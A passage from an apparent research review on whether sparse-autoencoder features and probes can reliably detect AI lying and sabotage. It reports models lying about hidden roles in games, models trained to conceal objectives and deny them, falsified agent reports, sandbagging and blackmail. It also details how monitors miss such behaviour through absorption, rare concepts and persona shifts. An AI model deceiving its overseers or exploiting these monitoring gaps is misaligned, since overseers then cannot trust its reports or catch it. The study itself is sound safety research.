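| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | SAE |

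Each researcher classified between 45% and 51% of the features as well-explained. Most of the rest, 43% to 46% of all features, had noisy activations. Better labels cannot fix a noisy feature because there is nothing coherent to describe, so a developer would have to retrain the SAE.

Incoherent splitting was rare, with at most 57 cases, but it is a particular hazard for monitoring. One feature was on at words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but off at "state", while another was on only at "state". A reviewer who read either label alone would have found nothing wrong with it, so someone monitoring the "sta" feature would not know that it missed "state". The main Arabic-script feature had a similar exception for "al-".

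Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the features by score alone. This correctly identified only 10% of the noisy features in their reference set and classed 58% of them as well-explained. A stricter rule might have caught more, because theirs accepted labels with an average score above 0.35, even though guessing would score about 0.5.

The human results are rough too. Each researcher judged only 85 to 106 features fully by hand, and a simple classifier extended these judgements to the other 16,000 or so. On 233 reference features, the hand judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 out of 1 on macro-F1, a standard measure of accuracy, and the classifier's judgements scored only 0.23 to 0.29. One team member produced the reference answers with a language model, and the sample over-represented difficult cases. Kim and colleagues consider the results good enough to identify the main source of failure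 but unreliable for individual features, which a safety case depends on.

Developers who take labels from a public library have the same problem. Neuronpedia, the site that supplied most of the labels and texts for DECODE, publishes labels for many open models. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used Neuronpedia's labels to train a model that writes new ones, but only after filtering them, because they varied so much in reliability.

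### Whether a feature activates on new texts of the same kind

When a label predicts activations badly, the label or the feature may be at fault. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that scores based on labels make it hard to tell which. EleutherAI ran into this problem in 2024, when it asked a model to write ten texts from a label alone and checked whether they activated the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 labels, the texts didn't. The labels might have left out essential context, or the model might have written poor examples.

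Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left the label out of the procedure. They collected 15 excerpts that activated a feature, had a language model write ten similar texts, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. In early trials, they also gave the model an automatically generated label, and fewer of the new texts activated the feature. They attributed this to labels that were too general and imprecise, which is the fault that detection and fuzzing are worst at finding.

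Most features had high sensitivity, but some with good explanation scores did not. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had an explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on no more than a fifth. The correlation between explanation score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

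Tian and colleagues tested whether the new texts were poor imitations. They mixed 62 new texts that had failed to activate their feature with texts that had activated it and with unrelated texts, and asked people to compare each with the feature's original examples. The raters found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% of the texts that had activated the feature, so the features had failed to activate on good imitations.

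These figures probably overstate how well labels predict activations across the whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues tested only features that activated on at least 15 excerpts in 2 million tokens and still activated when they shortened the excerpts. These conditions removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionary. Grosse's high-concern features would activate too rarely to meet the first condition.

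Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, in all seven types of SAE compared. Training a larger dictionary to cover rare concepts may therefore add features but make them less reliable on average. One known cause of lower sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays off because a more specific one such as "algebra" activates in its place.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

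Label recall and feature sensitivity both sound like the number that an argument from silence needs, which is the detection rate. They answer different questions:

| Measure | Starting from | Share counted |
|---|---|---|
| Label recall | Real activations of the feature | Those that a reader could predict from the label |
| Feature sensitivity | New texts like those that activate the feature | Those on which the feature is active |
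| Detection rate | Episodes of the behaviour, such as lying | Those in which the feature is active |

Like the grading of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, label recall starts from cases in which the feature is already on. To turn it round, one also has to know how common the feature and its subject are:

P(feature on | label fits) = P(label fits | feature on) × P(feature on) ÷ P(label fits)

If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, its label has a recall of 90%, and the label fits one token in 1,000, then the feature is active on only 0.9 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.001, or 9%, of the tokens the label describes. A developer who mistook the 90% recall for the feature's detection rate would overstate that rate by a factor of ten.

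Feature sensitivity does test the useful direction, from text to feature. But its test texts imitate those that already activate the feature, so it cannot reveal whole categories that the feature never covered. For example, a feature labeled "deception" might activate mainly on scam emails. Its label recall would be high because scam emails are deceptive, and its sensitivity would be high because new scam emails would reliably activate it. The feature could still stay inactive every time a model told its user that a failing program had passed its tests.

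A feature can also detect lies well when its label describes it poorly. For example, a feature labelled "formal apologies" might be active whenever a model lies, perhaps because the model represents both as awkward situations. It would have a perfect detection rate but poor label recall, and a developer who chose features by their labels would never monitor it. A high detection rate doesn't show that the label is accurate, since a feature that is active at every token detects every lie.

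The detection rate also depends on factors that the other two measures don't involve, including whether the dictionary contains a suitable feature and where the developer sets the threshold. Measuring it requires episodes in which a model is known to have lied.

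## Lies told while features labelled "deception" stayed silent

Games with secret roles are convenient for studying such cases because the rules determine which statements are lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler for language models and found that features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly did not activate when a model lied about its role.

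### A game that rewards one lie

The game has three Liberals and two Fascists, one of whom is the Fascist Leader. The Fascists win at once if the players elect the Leader president, and the Liberals win if ten rounds pass without this happening. The prompt contains an invented record of the first five rounds, so every model enters at the same point. The model plays the Leader, whom three players have just nominated, and two players demand to know whether it is Liberal or Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon offenders. The model then has to write its speech, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth.

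All 38 models lied at least once. Claude Opus 4 promised to answer "directly and honestly" and then claimed to be a Liberal. DeLeeuw and colleagues also tested six models on a version that replaced the political factions with snails and slugs, and all six lied at least once.

The headline result, that models lied at least once, is weak evidence of how often they lie. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10 games, and a model that lies at that rate has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten games. The prompt also opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, so the results can't support conclusions about spontaneous lying, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge.

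Neither weakness matters much for testing a detector, because the test only needs a supply of lies. The role-play setting matters more, because a model may process "I am a Liberal" as a move in a game. A feature that stays inactive here could still activate when the model lies to its user outside role-play.

### Four quiet features and one active one

To look inside a model, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it. They searched a dictionary of about 16,000 features for labels containing words such as "deception" and "falsehood", and reported on five features:

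| Feature | Label | While the model lied |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Off in most examples |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Off in most examples |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Off in most examples |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Off in most examples |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably on |

The game contains no news, so we wouldn't expect the news feature to activate. But we would expect the feature for political falsehoods to activate, because a presidential candidate was lying in a speech just before a vote, which fits that feature's label very closely.

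The secrecy feature is harder to interpret. The game's rules involve secret loyalties and hidden roles, so the feature may have responded to the setting and might also activate for an honest Liberal. DeLeeuw and colleagues give no figures for honest players. Without a false alarm rate, we cannot tell whether this feature's activation is evidence of lying.

They also don't report detection rates, how many lies they examined, or what counted as an activation. An appendix describes features 14971 and 1741, along with the secrecy feature, as "consistently flagged", which could refer to the keyword search or to the activations.

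If the silence was as general as the main text suggests, even a small sample would weaken the case for treating a feature's silence as evidence of honesty. A feature with a true detection rate above 26% would stay off in all of ten lies less than 5% of the time. Even at 26%, with no false alarms, silence would favour honesty by a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. If the feature stayed off in all of thirty lies, the plausible detection rate would fall below 10%. The calculation assumes that the lies are independent, so it overstates the evidence when they all follow from nearly the same transcript.

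### Steering deception and steering bananas

DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop the lying. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company whose tool lets users set a feature anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (fully amplified). They hand-picked more than 100 features, most with labels about deception, scheming or concealment and some with labels about identity or reporting.

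Turning the deception features down did not produce honest answers. Llama, playing the leader of the slugs, still claimed to be a snail, whether the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. Suppressing the feature for bananas did keep the model from mentioning them.

An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but left the model barely coherent. Amplifying the feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies, although nothing in that label suggests honesty. Amplifying "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. At least one label was therefore relevant to lying, but its feature was useful only for causing lies.

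The banana result shows that the tool works, but the comparison is uneven. The model can pass the banana test just by avoiding a topic, but to pass the deception test it has to give up a winning move after being told to win at all costs. A fairer control would be a feature tied to another decision, such as whether to refuse a request.

Failure to steer also says little about detection. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had models play a different game of hidden impostors. They ignored labels when choosing features and took those that differed most between a model told to be honest and one told to be dishonest. Two of these features detected deception well in the game, yet steering with them didn't make the model lie less. (The test was to tell impostors from crewmates, so a feature that registered the player's role and no lie at all would also have done well.)

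Steering can also work where a classifier fails. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, computed a direction in Llama 3.1 70B from the difference between activations on honest and deceptive cases at the last token of the prompt. Steering against this direction turned 86% to 97% of the model's fabricated answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions, although the number of cases was small. A classifier using activations at the same token could barely tell honest from deceptive cases, with a balanced accuracy of 53%. Researchers can evidently steer a close relative of the Llama that DeLeeuw and colleagues studied away from some lies, but the features that DeLeeuw and colleagues found by searching labels did not let them do so.

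### The insider-trading test

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted Llama's replies by whether the model executed the trade, found a trade without executing it, or did neither, which counted as a refusal. They then plotted the replies by the activations of all the features together. Executed trades and refusals formed separate clusters with the feature dictionaries for both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama. They conclude that the activations hold useful information that the labels don't capture.

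But these categories don't correspond to lies and truths, since a model can trade on a tip and say so openly. The features that best separated the two groups had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". A reply that places an order contains quantities and order codes, so the clusters may reflect only what the replies were about.

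Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* describes experiments in which the security company started a model on a subtly harmful answer about medicine, law or security. The company then trained a classifier to predict from the activations whether the model would continue or correct itself. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.80. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The same activations predicted the subject of the question with an AUC of 0.999, and for five of the six pairs of subjects, what the classifier learned from one did not help on the other.

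### Representing deception and deceiving

The silence of the four features in Gemma has at least three possible explanations. The simplest is that their labels are wrong or too broad. For example, a feature labelled "harmful intent" might respond only to stories about villains.

An accurately labelled feature can also activate only on text about deception, as the secrecy and betrayal features in Claude 3 Sonnet may do. The sentence "I am a Liberal" is not about deception. A model that says it as a lie has to track its real role and the advantage of hiding it, but it may not need the general concept of deception.

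Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define lying without reference to the concept of deception. A reply is a "knowing falsehood" if it asserts something the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence about the belief: the transcript states the fact, the model gives the true answer once the pressure to lie is removed, or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact. The wording of a reply does not determine whether it is a lie. In one experiment, two models with different hidden goals both deny having a particular goal, which is a lie from the model that has it and honest from the other.

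The third explanation is that the dictionary has no feature for the model's own lying. Gemma's dictionary is about 2,000 times smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Even without such a feature, combinations of other features may contain information about lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared lie detectors trained on the activations of Gemma 2 27B with detectors trained on SAE features from the same layer. The detectors trained on features did about as well, though usually slightly worse.

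Such a combination may not look like deception to a reader. A LessWrong post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Anthropic and collaborators had trained to hide an objective, for use in audits. It compared 3,573 pairs of replies, one concealing the objective and one admitting it, and reported 43 features that were more active on the concealing replies. One of the most closely examined features responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to flattery such as "excellent question". The evidence is rough, because one of the five features listed as significant does not meet the post's own threshold, and because the model was processing prewritten replies, which makes this a test of evasive style more than of lying.

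One experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would record the same features on a story about a liar, on the model's own lies, and on honest statements with the same wording. They would also train a classifier on the raw activations. A feature that activated only on the story would be tracking deception as a topic. If the classifier detected the lies but no combination of features did, the dictionary would have missed information present in the activations.

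### An opposite result from the same features

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, also steered Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire's tool, and the labels were a much better guide to its behaviour. They were mainly studying why models sometimes claim to be conscious, and chose features related to deception and role-play. One was labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods"; steering with that label had made no difference to the slugs. To test whether the features affect honesty in general, they asked the model the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. The model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Suppression gave the better result in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

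That is a large difference, and random disturbance is a poor explanation for it, because steering equally hard in either direction should then do similar damage. But Berg and colleagues report no score for the unsteered model, so amplification may have made the answers worse while suppression did nothing. In that case, turning the features down would not make a model more honest. They also report no TruthfulQA scores for steering unrelated features. Zenity Labs showed why such a control matters. Steering a model towards "desperation" raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 20%, but a random direction raised it to 17%, and directions for subjects such as geography had a similar effect.

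TruthfulQA is also an imperfect test of lying. A model that repeats a misconception may have learned it as fact, and a model with its role-play features turned up may answer in character.

The two studies are compatible. Berg and colleagues kept feature settings within ±0.6, the range in which they say Goodfire's features are most stable, and set two to four features at a time. DeLeeuw and colleagues used settings up to ±1, mostly on one feature at a time, and gave the model a strong reason to lie. The features could influence how readily a model says false things without controlling whether it lies to win a game. But neither study reports how often these Llama features activate when the model lies, which is the main measurement needed to treat their silence as evidence of honesty.

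### Whether lie detectors carry over to new settings

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of *The Secret Agenda* as of December 2026. Most newer work on lie detection uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations from known lies and honest statements. A probe doesn't need a feature label, but it may learn something specific to its training examples.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with simple material, such as contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on more realistic deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso followed this approach with Microsoft's Phi-4, and their probes reached AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 in the impostor game.

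In other cases, probes fail badly on kinds of statement they were not trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports probes on Llama 3.3 70B that scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another unusual kind of lie scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it tended to rank them the wrong way round. Training on all the kinds together fixed the problem, which suggests that they share a signal that narrow training misses. Luikham found a similar weakness in probes that classify the type of deception. After training on instructed lies, they recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

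A probe's perfect score on new topics can be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about history scored 1.000 on lies about geography and science. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, while every honest answer came from a short direct question. *Rift* notes that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt.

Plain-language descriptions can help with this problem. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, split the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into their main directions of variation. A language model read the texts at each extreme of a direction and judged whether the contrast seemed to be about deception in a way that would carry over to new settings. Probes restricted to the best-rated directions closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable result on insider trading, but only 25%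 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Using descriptions to choose which signals to test is more modest than using them to certify that a signal is reliable.

A probe with a high AUC can also have a low detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified reports by AI agents and found an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases, and with 1% it caught 18.9%. The likelihood ratio of silence is 0.98 ÷ 0.432, about 2.3, at the 2% threshold and 0.99 ÷ 0.811, about 1.2, at the 1% threshold. A developer who quoted only the AUC would make the probe's silence sound far more reassuring than it is.

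The best evidence for broad transfer comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. They trained probes, some of which read many layers and tokens at once, on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Half of the transcripts contain a lie, which can almost always be identified from the transcript alone. To check an agent, the researchers insert a question after each of its actions, such as whether it did anything the user hadn't asked for. They then supply the answers "Yes" and "No" separately and compare the probe's scores for the two, which indicates whether "No" would be a lie. This method reached an AUC of 98.7% on one set of tasks in which agents pursued a secret goal, slightly ahead of the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data.

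The probes also detected lies that could not be identified from transcripts. For five of eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, they distinguished false denials from true ones with AUCs between 90.4% and 99.7%. An earlier study had found probes ineffective on seven of these models. Comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied worked about as well, with a median AUC of 91.3% against 90.8% for one of the main probes.

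One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when its instructions said that the user was an enterprise customer. When the model denied this goal to enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the denials at a false alarm rate of 2%, so silence had a likelihood ratio of about 16 in favour of honesty. When the model denied it to free users, the probe flagged 2% of the denials, the same as its false alarm rate, and the ratio fell to 1. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that in some sense believes the denial. They warn that testing a model before release may reveal nothing if the harmful persona is not active.

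## Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test and what a feature dictionary leaves out

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAE features with linear probes at detecting harmful intent, a task that matters outside interpretability research. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs could do anything that simpler methods could not. They reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that an ordinary linear probe did better.

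### Finding harmful intent in a prompt

The detectors were meant to identify harmful user requests from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Only the request counted, so a harmful prompt remained harmful even with a successful jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

For training, Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from the public collection HarmBench and harmless ones from another, Alpaca, then disguised some of each. One jailbreak told the model to act out the request as a character in a coming-of-age show. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful text but asked only how many words it contained. The hardest test used prompts from other collections with new disguises, including two more jailbreaks and requests to repeat a harmful-looking text in capitals or find synonyms for its key words. They trained on 4,046 prompts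 and tested on 1,014 new prompts of the same kinds and 3,850 prompts of new kinds.

| What the probe read | AUC, training prompts | AUC, new prompts of the same kinds | AUC, new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| The SAE's copies of them | 0.999 | 0.998 | about 0.95 |
| Copies from an SAE given extra training on chats | 0.999 | 0.998 | about 0.96 |

(Smith and colleagues give the lower two rows as losses relative to the raw activations; the table subtracts them.)

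Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions made almost no difference to the probe's results on familiar kinds of prompt. On new kinds, the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from about one in 1,000 to one in 20. The reconstructions had evidently lost information about harmful intent, and a developer who tested only on familiar prompts would not have noticed the loss.

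Probes that used the features also fell short. The best single feature could not separate the training prompts properly. Groups of roughly 5 to 20 features separated them almost perfectly, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds of prompt. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Extra training on chats closed only about half of the gap.

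The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAE, as the DeepMind researchers acknowledge. One of the SAE features that best separated the two original collections responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this difference and others like it before the final test, so the ordinary probe also benefited from what the features had revealed.

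A simple classifier could detect harmful intent from the activations almost without error, although no single feature detected it as accurately. A developer monitoring a "harmful intent" feature could therefore see it fail to activate on a prompt whose harmful intent was easy to detect from the same activations.

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons. Harmful intent may be a loose mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no feature for it. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Its features may also represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal, so limiting a probe to a few features would not keep it from relying on those patterns. They guess that several of these explanations are true at once. Better training could fix a badly learned concept, but it could not add a feature for something the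 model does not represent as a single concept.

### A change of direction, and the reply

Other comparisons were similarly discouraging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAE-based probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. According to Smith and colleagues, the safety organisation Apollo Research also found that ordinary probes were better at detecting deceptive behaviour.

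The main exception is a 2024 Anthropic study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, in which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained detectors for prompts about bioweapons. On prompts translated into other languages or computer encodings, the feature-based detector had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one that used raw activations. But the researchers had trained the feature dictionary mostly on biology text, which they added because they already knew what they wanted to detect.

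Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority but keep SAEs as a tool for exploration. Google DeepMind went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. The team gave up its goal of reverse-engineering whole networks and now judges methods by their results on specific tasks, starting with the simplest method that might work. It wrote that the approximation error of feature dictionaries "shows no signs of going away". It still considers SAEs powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, but prefers to build a labelled dataset when it knows what it wants to study. Google DeepMind also released a new collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, later in December.

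Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-intent test could not support the conclusions drawn from it. Even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a probe restricted to a few of its features might generalise to new data no better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs work. He thought a fairer test would let people choose the probe's features based on their understanding of them. Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the datasets'. The SAE could then have found the right feature for predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request, and still have done worse than the ordinary probe on this test.

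One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision rested on several failures, including failed attempts to make models forget selected knowledge, and on known flaws in SAEs, such as missing features. The researcher added that if SAEs were a great advance, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

Many people had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", in which researchers list everything a model represents and check the list for dangers. Marks conceded that these people had good reason to be disappointed, though he had never thought interpretability had to be exhaustive to be useful. Grosse's sketch needs something close to enumerative safety, at least for sabotage, because its central claim fails if the monitored features miss any form of sabotage.

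### What the SAE's copy omits

Reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the features do not reproduce, is the most direct measure of a dictionary's incompleteness. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, it was up to 35% of the variance. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical size of the error was up to √0.35, or about 59%, of an activation's typical distance from the average activation.

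A developer can also run the model with the copies in place of its real activations and see how much worse it predicts text. One common score is:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) ÷ (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal prediction error, L_SAE is its error with the copies, and L₀ is its error with the activations set to zero. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.995 for one SAE on Gemma 2 2B. That SAE needed about 1,300 active features per token to reach this score, while the dictionary that EleutherAI tested used about 50.

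A score of 0.995 is less impressive than it sounds because the scale's baseline is the model with these activations set to zero, which performs very badly. Suppose setting them to zero raises the error from 2.5 to 12.5. A score of 0.995 then leaves an extra error of 0.05, which means the model typically gives the correct next token about 5% less probability.

Explained variance and recovered loss also do not always improve together. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models for *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. Allowing more active features barely changed the explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions.

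Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so rare events hardly affect them. Suppose a model represents a plan to deceive on one token in a million, and the SAE loses the plan completely, adding 10 units of prediction error on that token. The average error rises by 0.00001, too little to notice.

The reconstruction error, the part of the activations that an SAE leaves out, also contains usable information. When Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the error alone, it recognised bioweapons prompts about as well as classifiers trained on the features or the raw activations. They suggest that the sparsity penalty makes SAEs underestimate how strongly features activate, which leaves a trace of each active feature in the error. Google DeepMind points out that larger SAEs learn features for concepts that were previously part of the error, so this underestimation cannot be the whole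 explanation for what SAEs leave out.

### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept must be to get its own feature. They took 100 to 200 one-word names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), counted how often each name occurred in text like their training data, and checked whether each dictionary had a feature for it. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of working features.

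N can be much smaller than the dictionary's nominal size. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the 34 million features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million features, which puts the threshold near one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

They used the same rule to estimate that a dictionary would need a billion working features, 83 times as many as they had, to include a concept found once in a billion tokens. Training compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of data. The data would probably have to grow in proportion to the features, so compute would rise by a factor of about 83², or 7,000.

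If a widely used model processes a billion tokens a day, as assumed earlier for the rollback rule, something that occurs once in a billion tokens would occur about once a day.

The kind of training text also matters. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text similar to the model's early training data, with no conversations in the format Claude uses with users. Such text contains many stories about betrayal but presumably few examples of an AI assistant misleading its user. A dictionary trained on it could easily have several features for deception as a subject and none for the assistant's own lies. The chat and biology examples suggest that adding relevant text helps, but a developer first has to know which text is relevant.

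More text does not help if two things always occur together in it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate two features that always coincide without further assumptions. If every harmful plan in the data belonged to a fictional character, the SAE might learn one feature for both. Grosse's combined rule would then fail, because it depends on distinguishing a plan from a story about a plan.

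### Absorption

Even when a dictionary contains a feature for a concept, that feature may fail to activate on some instances of the concept for no obvious reason. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for "short" activates instead.

The model still uses the fact that "short" begins with S. The direction of the "short" feature includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction, and the feature activates about five times as strongly as the main "starts with S" feature would, so it supplies a similar amount of first-letter information. Removing the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers took out the "starts with S" component, removing the rest of the feature no longer had a significant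 effect.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" is their sum. Under the training loss given earlier, the penalty is 2λ if the SAE uses one feature for each direction. If the SAE instead gives the "short" feature the summed direction, which has length √2, it can rebuild the activation equally well with that feature alone, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Training therefore pushes the SAE to turn off the general feature whenever the specific one is on.

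Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where they knew the true features. A general feature occurred in 25% of samples, and a specific one occurred in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE's version of the general feature did not activate when the specific one was present, so it missed a fifth of the samples that contained the general feature.

They then found absorption in every one of the several hundred SAEs they tested on real language models. None identified first letters as well as a linear probe. The "starts with S" feature had an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of 0.81, so its miss rate could be as high as 32%. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, which fits the lower sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in larger ones. Smith and colleagues report that a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, has substantially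 reduced absorption.

Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most when someone needs a feature to track a behaviour completely, such as deception. Absorption occurs when a general concept has more specific forms, and deception has many. If an SAE learned a feature for false reports about software tests, it could reduce its sparsity penalty by leaving its general deception feature off in those cases. The label of the active feature might mention only software tests.

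### Two dictionaries for the same model

If an SAE found the model's own list of features, a second SAE trained on the same data should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, checked this by changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting values. They paired the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

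Llama 3 8B dictionaries with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. About 35% of the features in any one of nine Pythia dictionaries had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had good labels. One, for definite articles and similar words in legal text, had an explanation score of 0.91. Any single training run therefore misses some features that a person could understand and might want to monitor.

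How much SAEs disagree depends on their type and size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the small model GPT-2 and used a looser test that compared only decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The latter often responded to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them barely affected the model's predictions. As a group, they occupied much the same part of activation space in every run, which suggests that each SAE had divided the same information differently.

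This is encouraging for explaining a model's typical behaviour but less reassuring for safety monitoring, because the unstable features were also rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. A feature for sabotage would be far rarer still and would have almost no effect on average predictions, however important it was.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a reproducible dictionary either. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With one common design, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction quality was already close to the reference. In one loosely matched pair of features from another design, one label described medical topics such as cancer and the other described mathematical expressions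 and code. The researchers recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever a conclusion depends on individual features.

### Why silence suffers more than a signal

These gaps do little to weaken a claim that something is present. Of the 32 London boroughs that Claude 3 Sonnet could name, about 60%, or 19, had features in its largest dictionary. Finding one of those features is enough to conclude that the model represents that borough, but a missing feature doesn't show that the model is ignorant of a borough, because it could also name the other 13.

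The DeepMind team can therefore recommend SAEs for discovery and prefer probes for detection without contradiction. An incomplete dictionary can help a researcher find a real hidden problem even if it misses others, but the researcher would need a complete dictionary to claim that no problem exists.

The sources of error also compound. Suppose a dictionary has a 60% chance of containing a suitable feature, as with the boroughs, and the feature activates in 80% of cases, as in the absorption simulation. Monitoring then catches 48% of cases, unless other features pick up some of the rest.

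Even much better dictionaries would miss a sizeable share of cases. Robert Wiblin's summary of his July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, describes a hope of picking up 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. Taken literally, that means catching 81% of cases, close to the 80% that one defender of Grosse's sketch hoped for, so the likelihood ratio of silence would again be limited to about 5.

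### What a developer could measure

A developer could begin by measuring reconstruction error on both ordinary text and transcripts of the behaviour in question, where lost information would matter. The result needs a baseline, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on models with random weights often match those trained on real models in both reconstruction and explanation scores.

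The DeepMind experiment provides a more specific test that a developer can use. The developer trains one probe on the raw activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them, then compares the two on kinds of examples that neither was trained on. A difference in performance shows that the dictionary has lost information about this behaviour. The developer can also collect cases that the raw-activation probe catches while every monitored feature is off, which is how Chanin and colleagues searched for absorption. If at least one monitored feature is on in each of 300 independent cases, the miss rate for similar cases is probably below 1%.

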